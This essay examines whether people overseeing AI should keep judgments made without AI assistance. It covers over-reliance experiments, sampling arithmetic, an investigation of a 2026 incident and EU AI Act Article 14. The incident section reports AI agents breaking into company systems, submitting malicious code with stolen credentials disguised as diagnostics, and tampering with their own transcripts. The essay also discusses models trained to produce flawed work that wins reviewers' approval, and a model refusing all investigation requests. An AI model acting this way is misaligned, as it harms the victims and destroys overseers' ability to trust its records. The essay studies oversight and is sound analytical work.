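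It may have worked for the trainees and not for the doctors because the trainees had committed to a reason as well as an answer. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished her work, and the misleading advice was that her silence showed she wasn't engaged. A trainee who had already chosen a reason based on the notes could see what the advice had left out. A doctor who thinks she heard a murmur has less to support her judgment when a system with an excellent reputation reports that the heart is normal. Another possible explanation is that the trainees received good and bad advice equally often, while the doctors began with a system that was right nine times out of ten. No experiment has yet separated these explanations, and the groups differed in many other ways.

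The best-known earlier result is less specific to judging before seeing the AI's answer than people sometimes assume. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictures of meals and choose a substitute. The simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the pictures. When it did, people who saw its suggestion and explanation immediately picked the ingredient it named 64% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. With three designs meant to make people think, they picked the AI's ingredient 48% of the time and the right one 27% of the time. Only one of those designs required an answer before the AI's suggestion appeared. Another made people wait thirty seconds for the suggestion, and the third made them click to see it. Results didn't differ significantly among the three designs.

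People without AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the same pictures, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. People also liked those designs less.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) measured how people's initial judgments changed after they saw an AI's assessment. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements from three mock criminal cases and rated the defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. In the third case, a fictitious AI system's assessment contradicted the statements. Among people who judged the case before seeing that assessment, 66% initially gave the answer the statements supported, but only 43% did after seeing it. That was not significantly higher than the 34% among people who saw the AI's assessment from the start.

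The AI's wrong advice misled people mainly by making them unsure, rather than by persuading them to adopt its view. Of the 74 people who judged first, 32 settled on "medium" and only ten ended up agreeing with the AI. This matters for oversight because an engineer who has found a real bug may approve the code without believing it is sound, if the critic's clean report makes her doubt her finding and she faces a deadline.

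An assistant that responds to a person's own answer might weaken that first judgment further. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), the AI explained why its choice was better than the one the participant had made. People who saw these explanations after giving their own answer followed wrong advice about as often as people who saw an ordinary explanation from the start. The researchers suggest that the explanations were persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of judging first.

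The extra time is a weak objection to recording a first view before seeing the AI's output. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool and found that requiring a provisional decision first didn't lengthen the task. Reviewing a large code change is different work, but the engineer has to read the change whether or not they record a first view.

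### Keeping both judgments

The DeepMind and heart-sound experiments differ in who settles a disagreement between the person and the AI. At DeepMind, a simple rule assigned the decision to people whenever the AI's confidence was low, and unaided raters never learned the AI's answer. In the heart-sound study, each participant had to settle the disagreement alone, just after learning that a supposedly excellent system disagreed with her.

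An overseer who uses only their first judgment, made before seeing the AI's assessment, avoids the AI's mistakes but also loses its help. In mock trials run by Agudo and colleagues, the AI was right in two of the three cases. Among people who saw its assessment before judging, 63% got both of those cases right, compared with 35% of those who judged without it.

A bank or hospital that records the first reviewer's verdict can instead send the case to a second reviewer when that verdict and the AI's disagree. The second reviewer should see the evidence before learning who gave which verdict. How much she adds will depend on whether she is better than the first reviewer at telling which verdict is wrong.

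Comparing doctors' first answers with the AI's across many cases can also show that something has changed. If a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time, as assumed earlier, a hospital making this comparison would have seen disagreement rise from about a quarter of recordings to four in five. It couldn't have told from this whether the doctors or the system had got worse, but it would have had reason to investigate. Only six of the 48 participants in the heart-sound study mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable.

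## When an unassisted check is too weak to matter

Comparing doctors' first answers with an AI's is useful only because the doctors are usually right. If they had been guessing, the hospital would have learned nothing from the disagreements. Likewise, the independence of the bank's unaided engineer is worth protecting only if her judgments are more accurate than guesses.

An unassisted check is too weak to matter if the reviewer flags flawed and sound work at nearly the same rate, or if she sees so little of the work that nothing she finds would change a decision.

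To see how the flagging rates matter, suppose that one change in ten contains a flaw. The unaided engineer in the earlier example catches 20% of flaws and wrongly flags 10% of sound changes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a change she flags really is flawed is

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.18,

and the probability that a change she approves is flawed is 9%. If hers is the only check, her verdict should affect the bank's decision when a missed flaw does between about 4.5 and 10 times as much harm as a false alarm. Below that range, the bank should release even the changes she flags, and above it, the bank should send back even the ones she approves. If she caught only 12% of flaws, the range would shrink to between 7.5 and 9.2. It disappears when the two rates are equal, as they are for a coin toss.

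Low coverage can make a check weak even when the reviewer is perfect. If she recognises every flaw in the changes she reads, but reads only one in a hundred, she stops 1% of the flaws.

Unassisted checks become this weak for three main reasons. There may be too much to read, people may read the work and still be unable to tell whether it is sound, or someone may have shaped the work to win people's approval, leaving the flaws they tend to miss. Hiring more readers helps with the first problem but much less with the other two.

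### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers from AI safety organisations investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who had earlier proposed sandwiching, work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their methods and findings.

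They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and a message board where the agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process.

If the average transcript is three million tokens long and a person reads 20,000 tokens an hour, an ordinary pace for prose, one transcript takes 150 hours to read. Reading all of them would take roughly 195,000 hours, or nearly a hundred working years. Three people working twelve hours a day for six days have 216 hours between them, enough for about one and a half transcripts. They could have skimmed much of the computer output, but even reading ten times faster they would have finished only about fourteen.

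The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large trees of further agents. GPT-5.6 Terra, also from OpenAI, sorted messages by topic. The investigators spent about $400,000 in model credits provided by OpenAI, which also switched off safety filters that had initially interfered with the work. The analysis agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages.

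The investigators read many of the board's messages themselves, and passages from many transcripts. The analysis agents had usually picked these passages, but people also read some chosen at random and some that OpenAI's researchers recommended. The investigators had used AI because there was too much text to read, but it produced so much analysis that they didn't have time to read much of it from several of the twelve searches.

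Wijk and colleagues describe the analysis agents as often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed that some of the agents under investigation had tampered with their own transcripts, making a command appear to return output it had not produced. The investigators discovered this only on their third visit. A new search then found tampering in at least 96 transcripts, but also missed some cases.

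In one case, an agent in the incident used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face and labelled it as temporary diagnostics. An analysis agent understated the misconduct by not making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the submission. The investigators concluded that the behaviour was plainly deceptive. Once they had the relevant passage, they judged it better than either analysis agent did, but they needed the analysis agents to find such passages among billions of tokens.

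Critics of the investigation objected that GPT-5.6 Sol, which helped with the analysis, had taken part in the incident. About 5% of the agents involved ran on it, and nearly all the rest ran on an unreleased research model. A model that had cooperated with other agents in the attack might also cover for them in the analysis. Wijk and colleagues accept that they could not rule this out. They noticed no case of the model lying, but they are not confident they would have caught one. The model's independence from OpenAI's interests was also in doubt, because OpenAI supplied both the model and the data. OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it could redact non-public information from what they published.

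The objection is a good reason to use a different assistant, but unaided reading would still be infeasible. Wijk and colleagues write that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had, and the reading calculation supports this. More time would have helped only if they had also had dozens of readers.

Some evidence suggests that an assistant from another company would have had different blind spots. *how good are slop vestigators* had twelve models investigate another incident, in which OpenAI agents had used a German wiki as a message board. OpenAI's models were much worse than the others at tracing the activity to an AI company. They were also worse when the researchers altered the logs to make Anthropic's agents look responsible, so bias toward OpenAI probably wasn't the cause. But changing suppliers can create other problems. Anthropic's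 Claude Fable 5.1, for example, refused every request to investigate.

### What a small sample can find

People who can't read everything can read a random sample. Suppose that a share *p* of the records contain some behaviour and that a reader who sees such a record recognises the behaviour with probability *r*. The chance that she finds at least one case in *n* records is

1 − (1 − *pr*)ⁿ.

To find one with probability *C*, she needs

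*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *pr*)

records, rounded up. For a 95% chance, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Share of records with the behaviour | Chance of recognising it | Records needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | certain | 59 |
| 5% | 1 in 5 | 299 |
| 5% | 1 in 50 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | certain | 2,995 |

The smallest of these samples has surprisingly few records, and its size doesn't depend on how many there are in total, as long as there are many more than she reads. But the number rises quickly when what she is looking for is rare or she often fails to recognize it. In the last two rows, it exceeds the full set of 1,300 transcripts.

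The formula assumes that the set is large, the records are intact, the reader chooses them at random, and her chance of recognising the behaviour is the same each time, regardless of earlier records. In a set of 1,300, a behaviour found in one record in a thousand would appear in only one or two. If it appeared in one, she would have to read 1,235 records to have a 95% chance of finding it.

The investigators could not have read even a sample of 59 whole transcripts, which at 150 hours each would have taken almost 9,000 hours. They could instead have sampled short passages of 3,000 tokens, which take nine minutes each to read. Three people could have read about 1,400 of these in six days, which would have given them a 95% chance of seeing anything that appeared in at least one passage in 480, if they always recognised it. They could have checked, for instance, whether the agents often discussed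 the rules of their task.

But this kind of sampling would probably not have found the tampering. Suppose that 7% of transcripts contain tampering, roughly the share Wijk and colleagues report, and that each of those has one tampered passage out of a thousand. A reviewer would have to read about 43,000 passages, which would take more than 6,000 hours, to have a 95% chance of finding one. The tampering they found was obvious once they looked at it, so the difficulty was almost entirely the volume of text. Shorter passages also make tampering harder to recognize, because the investigators found both messages and reasoning difficult to interpret without a lot of context.

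A small sample can still change an important decision. On their second visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts and wanted to know how much of the attack these covered. They drew 100 random messages from the board and had an analysis agent try to trace each one to a transcript. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the agent traced only three of those. OpenAI later traced six of the fifteen, and estimated from a larger sample of its own that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then gave the investigators a much fuller set, from which they learned about the tampering. Fifteen messages were too few to measure the gap precisely but enough to show that it was large. An AI did the tracing, but a person could confirm each match it reported.

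### Work that people cannot judge

Reading more records helps much less when the behaviour is hard to recognise. In the table, a reader who recognises it one time in five needs 299 records. More reading helps her because some cases are easier to spot than others, and she will eventually meet an easy one. Suppose instead that spotting the behaviour takes knowledge that only one engineer in five has. An engineer without that knowledge will miss it however many records she reads, so if the bank picks one engineer at random, its chance of finding the behaviour is at most 20%. It would need to pick fourteen at random to have a 95% chance that at least one has the knowledge. If no engineer has it, adding readers doesn't help either.

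In the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith asks where human judgment fails in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. He thinks AI will have to do much of this research because human researchers are slow and scarce, so it matters which of it people could evaluate.

Carlsmith thinks the easiest work to evaluate is the kind where success means raising a number, such as a model's score on a test. Much alignment research is harder to evaluate than that but resembles ordinary science, in which researchers run experiments that others can repeat. He is fairly optimistic about this empirical work because people have a good record of evaluating such science. He is less optimistic about conceptual research, where there may be no experiment to run and people can evaluate an argument only by thinking about it. Researchers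 already disagree about which existing alignment research is good, which suggests that their unaided judgment of it is weak.

The bank's engineer can also check some changes more easily than others. She can time payments to see whether one change speeds them up, and test whether another fixes a rounding error. But if the code-writing model produces an argument that its new permission scheme will stay safe under every future use, she has to judge the argument itself.

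Carlsmith argues that even if people could solve the alignment problem on their own, this would show only that they can evaluate research by other people, not that they can evaluate research by AIs. A researcher usually has good reason to think that a colleague was honestly trying to get a result right. Carlsmith calls relying on such evidence process-focused evaluation, as opposed to evaluating the output alone, and the evidence may be harder to get about an AI. So an engineer who reads AI-written code as carefully as she reads a colleague's may have less reason to trust it, even if she notices the same things.

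Carlsmith suggests starting with the empirical work. AI systems could do large amounts of research that people can check by experiment, and some of it could improve the methods for evaluating everything else. This partly answers the circularity objection, because people would have reasons to trust the first results without taking an AI's word for them. Moving on to conceptual work is less secure, because it again relies on methods tested only where the answers are known. He thinks there is a real chance of automating alignment research safely but finds failure "unfortunately plausible".

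He also assumes, for much of the argument, that the AI isn't working against its evaluators. If it is trying to get bad research accepted, the engineer reading without assistance has to deal with deception as well as the difficulty of the research.

### Work shaped to win approval

A person's check can also lose its power when developers use it to train the system it is meant to check. Carlsmith points out that evaluation matters so much for automating a task partly because developers can train on the evaluations. But the model can then learn from mistaken evaluations too.

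Suppose an engineer reviews 1,000 AI-written changes, of which 100 are flawed. She catches 80% of the flaws and wrongly flags 10% of the sound changes, so she approves 810 sound changes and 20 flawed ones. The developer then trains the model to write more changes like the ones she approved. The model may learn to write sound changes, or it may learn to write flawed ones that look sound to her. If it learns enough of what gets flawed changes past her, she will catch fewer of its later flaws, even though she is as skilled as before. She will also raise fewer objections, which the developer could easily mistake for a sign that the code has improved.

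In the worst case, her verdict is misleading. If the model's flawed code is tidier and better explained than its sound code, she may flag the sound code more often, and the code she approves would then be more likely to be flawed than the code she flags. Mitchell and colleagues have a similar worry about developers training agents on approvals from tired users.

Extra reading doesn't fix this, because training has adapted the output to the reader. The developer can keep some people's judgments out of training and model selection, and use them only to evaluate the finished model. This protection works whether or not those people have AI assistance. But it doesn't protect against a model that has learned what people in general find convincing, since the people held back probably find many of the same things convincing.

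### Testing the assistant

People who cannot check a piece of work themselves may still be able to check the AI assistant that reviews it. Someone who could never find a flaw in a three-million-token transcript can plant one and see whether the assistant reports it. She can judge the assistant's report because she already knows where the flaw is.

The sampling formula also applies to planted flaws. If an assistant finds all 59 planted flaws, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of flaws of that kind. If it misses one, the limit rises to about 8%. A person can therefore find out in a few days whether an assistant is fairly good at catching flaws like the planted ones, but not whether it fails rarely enough when one miss could be disastrous.

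Wijk and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. The transcripts didn't show when each action happened, so the investigators and their analysis agents built a method of estimating the times. OpenAI then looked up the true times of twenty actions. The method was accurate to within a few seconds for the ten actions where it relied on a time the agent had seen during its run, and to within a few minutes for the ten it had to estimate from neighbouring actions. This check gave good reason to trust most of the timeline and required people to read almost nothing.

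The investigators could have tested their analysis agents' moral judgment in the same way, by planting, say, twenty cases of clear misconduct with harmless-looking descriptions and counting how many the agents called deceptive. That would have measured the bias they noticed in the malicious code case, and it would have cost very little compared with $400,000.

*how good are slop vestigators* comes closest to testing whole investigations against known answers. It uses 38 findings from a published human report on the German wiki incident, chosen because an investigator could reach them from the logs. Each model had the logs and up to two hours to write its own report. The score combined coverage of the findings (70%) with the quality of the summary (30%). Claude Opus 5 had the best average at 51.5%, although it handed some of its runs over to an older model partway through. GPT-5.6 Sol, the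 model the Hugging Face investigators had used, scored 48.6% with two hours and 29% with ten minutes.

These scores are not catch rates, because the researchers gave no credit for a finding that a model got half right and limited each report to about 3,000 words, or around 80 words per finding. GPT-6 Astra scored only 38.4%, but it covered more findings when allowed a longer report, so the limit caused some of its omissions. Another model, Claude Fable 5.1, did most of the grading. The researchers checked 30 of its grades and agreed closely with 26, but they had seen its grades before finalizing their own.

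Even allowing for all this, the best models left out much that people had considered important. The test was also easier than the Hugging Face investigation in one respect, because the models received a fixed set of logs and never had to notice that most of the evidence was missing and ask for it, as the investigators did. If such an assistant reports no problems, that is therefore fairly weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

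### Limiting AI to work that people can judge

Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis in the Hugging Face investigation, wrote on X that the difficulty of overseeing AI agents is growing faster than the help better AI provides. The analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they studied, but the incident still wasn't easy to understand. He also expects later incidents to be harder. In this one, the agents reasoned in ordinary language and weren't much more capable than people, and the investigators had no strong reason to expect their AI assistants to sabotage the work. His view rests largely on one incident, but he tried both reading the records and delegating the reading.

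If he is right, people will not keep up with or without assistance, and the remaining option is Krueger's remedy of keeping AI to simpler tasks that people can judge without its help. Discussions of scalable oversight often use the example of an AI that runs a company. In *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, Krueger argues that nobody should be trying to build one and that there should be broad agreement against it.

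This would keep checks from being weak because the tasks are too hard, but they could still be weak because there is too much to check. Krueger himself expects that even for simpler tasks, all the available human labour would be too little to make AI robustly safe, so models would have to learn more from each human judgment. Someone replied that making models learn faster is also capabilities research, which Krueger was trying to avoid.

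In the longest reply beneath the post, the commenter who saw the danger in capable systems themselves argues that the limit is in the wrong place. If developers keep building more capable models but train them only on tasks with outside feedback, they will get systems very good at predicting and manipulating whatever the feedback measures. A world full of capable models that nobody has trained to act would also be unstable, because anyone could train one further and cause a catastrophe. The commenter thinks it would be more reasonable to ask developers to stop building such large models.

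A defender of the limit answered that the two requests don't conflict, since both would need people to be worried enough to coordinate. They added that models might not become agents for a long time if nobody trained them to act. Another participant pointed out that a program could ask a passive model for the best next action, carry it out and ask again. Developers have since built agents on a very large scale, which makes the defender's second argument much less convincing.

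The Hugging Face incident gives the longest reply some support. Each agent was assigned to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of secret data, and anyone with the answer could check whether it had the right data. A rule that restricted AI to tasks with checkable results might well have allowed that assignment. But people couldn't check the agents' conduct, which filled millions of tokens per agent.

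To make unassisted checks strong again, a limit would therefore have to cover how much an agent does as well as what it is asked to achieve. The bank could require its code-writing model to submit changes of no more than 200 lines and to stop before its log becomes too long for an engineer to read in an hour. The engineer could then review each change properly without an AI critic. The bank would get much less code, and a flaw spread over several changes might pass because each looks sound alone. The bank might accept these drawbacks for the software that moves money between accounts.

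A developer can make this decision for itself, but Krueger's proposal also needs other developers to hold back. A familiar objection is that someone else will build the more ambitious system anyway. Krueger answers that this is true only up to a point, because one developer's choice sometimes changes what the others consider acceptable. A commenter replied that sometimes, if one developer doesn't build it, another really will.

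## Whether human judgment has value beyond catching errors

The arguments for unassisted checks so far have all been about catching flaws or estimating how many get through. Some people think human judgment also matters for other reasons, and that dropping unassisted checks would be a loss even if they caught nothing extra.

### A test case with two panels

Suppose a bank has two panels of engineers review the same changes, one with an AI critic and one without. Of every 100 flaws, the unassisted panel catches 50, and the assisted panel catches the same 50 and 30 more. If the bank blocks a change when either panel objects, the unassisted panel can add only false alarms. Would the bank lose anything by dissolving the unassisted panel?

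The case is artificial. The bank would have to run both panels to learn whether the assisted one catches everything the other does, and even a long run without an exception wouldn't prove it. Engineers who always work with a critic may also lose the ability to work without one, and somebody has to take over if the critic breaks down. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, compares such workers to pilots, who must regularly fly without the autopilot, and recommends structured practice without AI.

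These are good reasons for a real bank to keep some unassisted review, but they all concern errors the bank may need to catch later. They don't apply under the test case's assumptions that the assisted panel's advantage is permanent and that the critic always works.

### Who knows what people want

The test case also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a flaw. That is reasonable for a rounding error but less so for a change to how long the bank holds unusual payments, since a longer hold stops more fraud but also delays more people's wages. *Human-AI Complementarity* argues that on questions about human preferences, people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI. It adds that people's values keep changing, and that an AI is unlikely to work out what they want in completely new situations without consulting them.

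The definition makes a customer right only about her own current preferences. If she prefers a longer hold, she can still be wrong about what she will prefer once her rent is late. She can also be wrong about what other customers prefer, and so can five engineers on a panel. A model trained on a million customers' complaints might predict those preferences better than the engineers do. So the argument gives the bank a reason to ask its customers, but no special reason to ask a panel of engineers. The bank may have authorised the panel to settle the trade-off, but having the right to decide doesn't make the panel accurate.

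The definition is even less help when the assistant has influenced the preference. Suppose that 60% of customers favour a one-day hold and the bank's assistant recommends no hold, which matches the wishes of the other 40%. If the customers discuss the question with the assistant and half of those who favoured the hold change their minds, the recommendation matches the wishes of 70%. By definition, the customers are right about their own preferences both before and after the discussion. The recommendation therefore fits them better, although the assistant has learned nothing about them.

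The customers may have changed their minds for a good reason. If the assistant truthfully told them that a one-day hold stops very little fraud, the bank should go by their later preference. But the assistant may instead have described the hold as an insult to honest customers without mentioning fraud. People form most of their preferences under other people's influence, so influence alone can't disqualify a preference. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that a person who has been manipulated, subliminally persuaded or strongly nudged may still respond to reasons, but has grounds not to regard the resulting decision as her own.

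The bank can't draw that distinction by looking only at preferences people formed with the assistant. It also needs to know what those people wanted beforehand, or what similar people who never consulted the assistant want, and then to ask what caused any difference. A panel that deliberates without AI provides this comparison, which an assisted panel can't provide however capable its assistant is. The earlier objection about influence applies here to the overseers' aims as well as their findings.

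The comparison doesn't show which preference is right, and it can miss influence that leaves a preference unchanged. *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgments 49% more often than people did on average, and users preferred the models that did so. If the assistant endorses an overseer's first opinion, she will show no change, even if a colleague would have talked her out of it. Members of the unassisted panel should therefore discuss the question with each other instead of each filling in a form alone.

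A supporter of assistance could reply that a manipulated preference is just another flaw, so an assisted panel that catches everything an unassisted panel catches would have caught it too. But the assisted panel would then be using the assistant's help to decide whether the assistant had manipulated it. The test case assumes that the assisted panel catches everything the unassisted panel does, and on questions of value, nobody could establish this without asking people who hadn't used the assistant.

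### Whether an overseer who needs AI can be responsible

Another argument for human judgment is that somebody must be responsible for what an AI system does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed their account of "meaningful human control" for autonomous weapons, when many governments and campaigners were calling for such control without a detailed theory of what it meant. A person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but has no meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control, drawing on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza.

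The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts, so that it would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different. For example, an image classifier correctly told wolves from huskies but wasn't tracking the animal. It had learned to look for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

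The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to meet two requirements. She must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. She must also understand that other people may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. It isn't enough for two people to meet one requirement each. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The bank would be in the same position if the critic's developer knew that it missed certain bugs, while the engineer who signed the approvals believed that it missed almost nothing.

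An engineer who can't follow the code without AI can still help satisfy the tracking condition, because the condition applies to people and their tools together. In the test case, the assisted panel meets the condition better than the unassisted one because a security hole is more likely to change the assisted panel's verdict. The condition would fail if the critic relied on an accidental sign of bad code, such as untidy formatting, but engineers reading alone can make that mistake too.

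Tracing is harder for the engineer to satisfy, but it doesn't require her to follow every step of the critic's reasoning. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who flies with a collision avoidance system. In a split-second emergency, he does what the system tells him by default, though he can override it. He relies on engineers and inspectors whose work he never sees. He has a duty to check beforehand, or have someone check for him, that the equipment will let him do what he ought to do, and the designers have a duty not to make that unduly difficult. Likewise, the engineer can answer for her decision to rely on the critic, even for code she couldn't have judged alone, if she knows which bugs it tends to miss, how often it misses them and what they could do to customers.

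She can't answer for that decision if everything she believes about the critic's reliability comes from the critic. If nobody else understands the critic either, the bank has her signature but no one who is properly responsible. To avoid this, somebody must test the critic without relying on its own reports, for instance by planting flaws for it to find. One person anywhere in the chain is enough, and that person could be the critic's designer, so the bank doesn't need a second panel to read every change. If AI systems become so complex that nobody can understand what they are capable of, an unassisted panel won't restore responsibility, because its members won't understand them either.

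Responsibility is valuable partly because it helps prevent errors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that tracing not only identifies someone to blame but also ensures that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm. Beyond preventing errors, responsibility allows people who have suffered harm to fairly hold someone to account.

### Whether people are owed a human's own reasons

Suppose a bank refuses a customer a loan because an AI model rated her a poor risk. She may feel the bank owes her more than a correct decision. She wants someone there to tell her why, listen to her response and change the decision if her response is good. A loan officer who can only repeat the model's output doesn't give her that, however accurate the model is.

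People who say that a decision-maker should have reasons of her own may mean that she worked them out without help, or only that she accepts them and can defend them. Judges adopt arguments from lawyers' briefs, and a judge who understands such an argument and can meet objections to it has made it her own. A loan officer can do the same with reasons from an AI assistant. If the assistant points out that the income on an application doesn't match the customer's bank statements, the officer can check the statements, agree and explain the problem to the customer, who has little interest in whether she had help. But if she has to go back to the assistant whenever the customer asks a further question, she hasn't made the reasons her own, because she is only relaying the assistant's answers.

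So the officer can use help to reach the decision, but she must be able to defend it on her own. If lending worked like the test case, few customers would prefer an unassisted panel, because it would give sincere reasons for some refusals that an assisted panel would have recognised as mistakes.

Some philosophers hold that reason can require people to defer to others. According to Joseph Raz, an authority is legitimate for a person when she would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by following its directives than by following her own judgment. The directives then replace her own weighing of those reasons. Linda Zagzebski similarly argues that a person should adopt someone else's belief in place of her own assessment if she conscientiously judges that doing so is more likely to lead her to the truth than working it out herself.

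A simple calculation supports them. Let the assistant be right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and the officer on 75%, and let their errors be independent. They disagree on

0.90 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.30,

or 30% of the questions, and on three-quarters of those the assistant is right. If the officer always defers, she is right 90% of the time. If she overrules the assistant in a third of their disagreements, chosen at random, she is right 85% of the time, and if she always overrules it, 75%. Unless she can tell which disagreements she is likely to win, using her own judgment makes her decisions worse.

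The officer has a strong reason to defer to the assistant if it is right more often than she is, but that doesn't settle what she owes the customer. She can give the assistant's accuracy as her own reason for the decision, and patients accept something similar when a doctor relies on a blood test. But the customer can't dispute that reason by pointing to facts about her own finances, as she wanted to. The bank can meet this complaint by having the assistant identify facts that the officer and the customer can both check.

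Raz also made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Choosing a career is probably one, and the trade-off between fraud and delayed wages may be another, at least for the customers who have to live with it. Estimating whether a borrower will repay is not such a matter. Zagzebski's argument has a different limit, because the officer must first judge that the assistant is more reliable than she is, and asking the assistant does not help her judge this.

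### How a human check can make matters worse

Responsibility and legitimacy can also be reasons against adding a human reviewer. Ben Green (2022) argues that policies requiring human oversight can legitimise faulty systems, because people are often unable to do what the policies expect of them, but their presence makes the systems seem safe enough to use. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such people "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. They take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

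The same worry appears in more recent work. Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is overseeing it.

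An unassisted panel can have these effects too. In the test case, the bank could truthfully tell its regulator that people review every change without AI. That sounds more reassuring than assisted review, though the panel adds no protection. If a flaw gets past both panels and customers lose money, the public may ask why engineers who had read the code didn't see it, even though the bank knew that those engineers miss half of all flaws. Keeping the panel may therefore be unfair to the engineers as well as misleading to everyone else.

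Gaube and colleagues' definition of oversight supports dissolving the panel. Under it, technology may assist the overseers, and oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, the unassisted panel in the test case adds nothing. But they also include judgments about justice and fairness among the overseer's tasks, and those judgments raise the problem of influenced preferences again.

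Green's objection is strongest when an organisation misrepresents what its reviewers can do. He wants governments to show that a form of human oversight works before they rely on it. The bank could do this by publishing the unassisted panel's catch rate, or by giving the panel a task it can do, such as deciding how to balance fraud against delays.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The text as it stood on 27 July 2026, which the European Commission published online as *Article 14*, does not oblige anyone to judge without AI. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, but probably not a model that writes a bank's software. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to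 understand a system's capacities and limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, and interpret that output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output and to stop the system.

The article clearly allows for assisted judgment, since it mentions interpretation tools as one way to understand the output. It comes closest to requiring independence in its rule on systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But the article doesn't forbid them to use software, and it allows exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

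Awareness of over-reliance is a modest requirement, since the raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* over-relied on full AI reports despite repeated warnings. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, discusses how hard the awareness requirement would be to enforce. It also argues that the Act doesn't adequately address how design and context cause over-reliance, because it focuses on providers.

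Article 14 says that oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It does not require human-AI complementarity, in which people and AI together do better than either alone, although *Human-AI Complementarity* says it does. A reviewer who lowered a system's average accuracy but stopped its most harmful mistakes could serve the article's aim.

As of October 2026, Article 14 doesn't yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for those that count as high-risk under EU product legislation. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030.

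The EU's data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. According to the World Economic Forum article, regulators expect any human reviewer of such a decision to have the authority to overrule it and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data. A reviewer can meet both expectations while using AI.

### What the second panel is still for

The bank in the test case can stop using its unassisted panel to look for rounding errors and security holes. Its customers still have a claim to a person who takes responsibility for decisions and can defend them, but an engineer or loan officer with an AI assistant can be that person. The arguments from responsibility and legitimacy support having a human who decides. They support unassisted judgment only for assessing the assistant's reliability, because nobody can responsibly defer to an assistant based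 only on its own assurances. The test case assumes that the bank already knows how reliable the critic is. A real bank would have to test this, and test again whenever the critic's developer released a new version.

Only the argument from human preferences supports keeping an unassisted panel to judge the work itself, and only for questions about what the bank should aim at. These questions come up far less often than code changes, so the panel could meet a few times a year. Its members need not be engineers, and customers would often be a better choice. How much the panel would achieve depends on how far AI assistants change what people want. The experiments on over-reliance don't settle that, because they measured people's answers to set questions, not their aims. People who use AI every day may also still be influenced by it when they serve on an unassisted panel.
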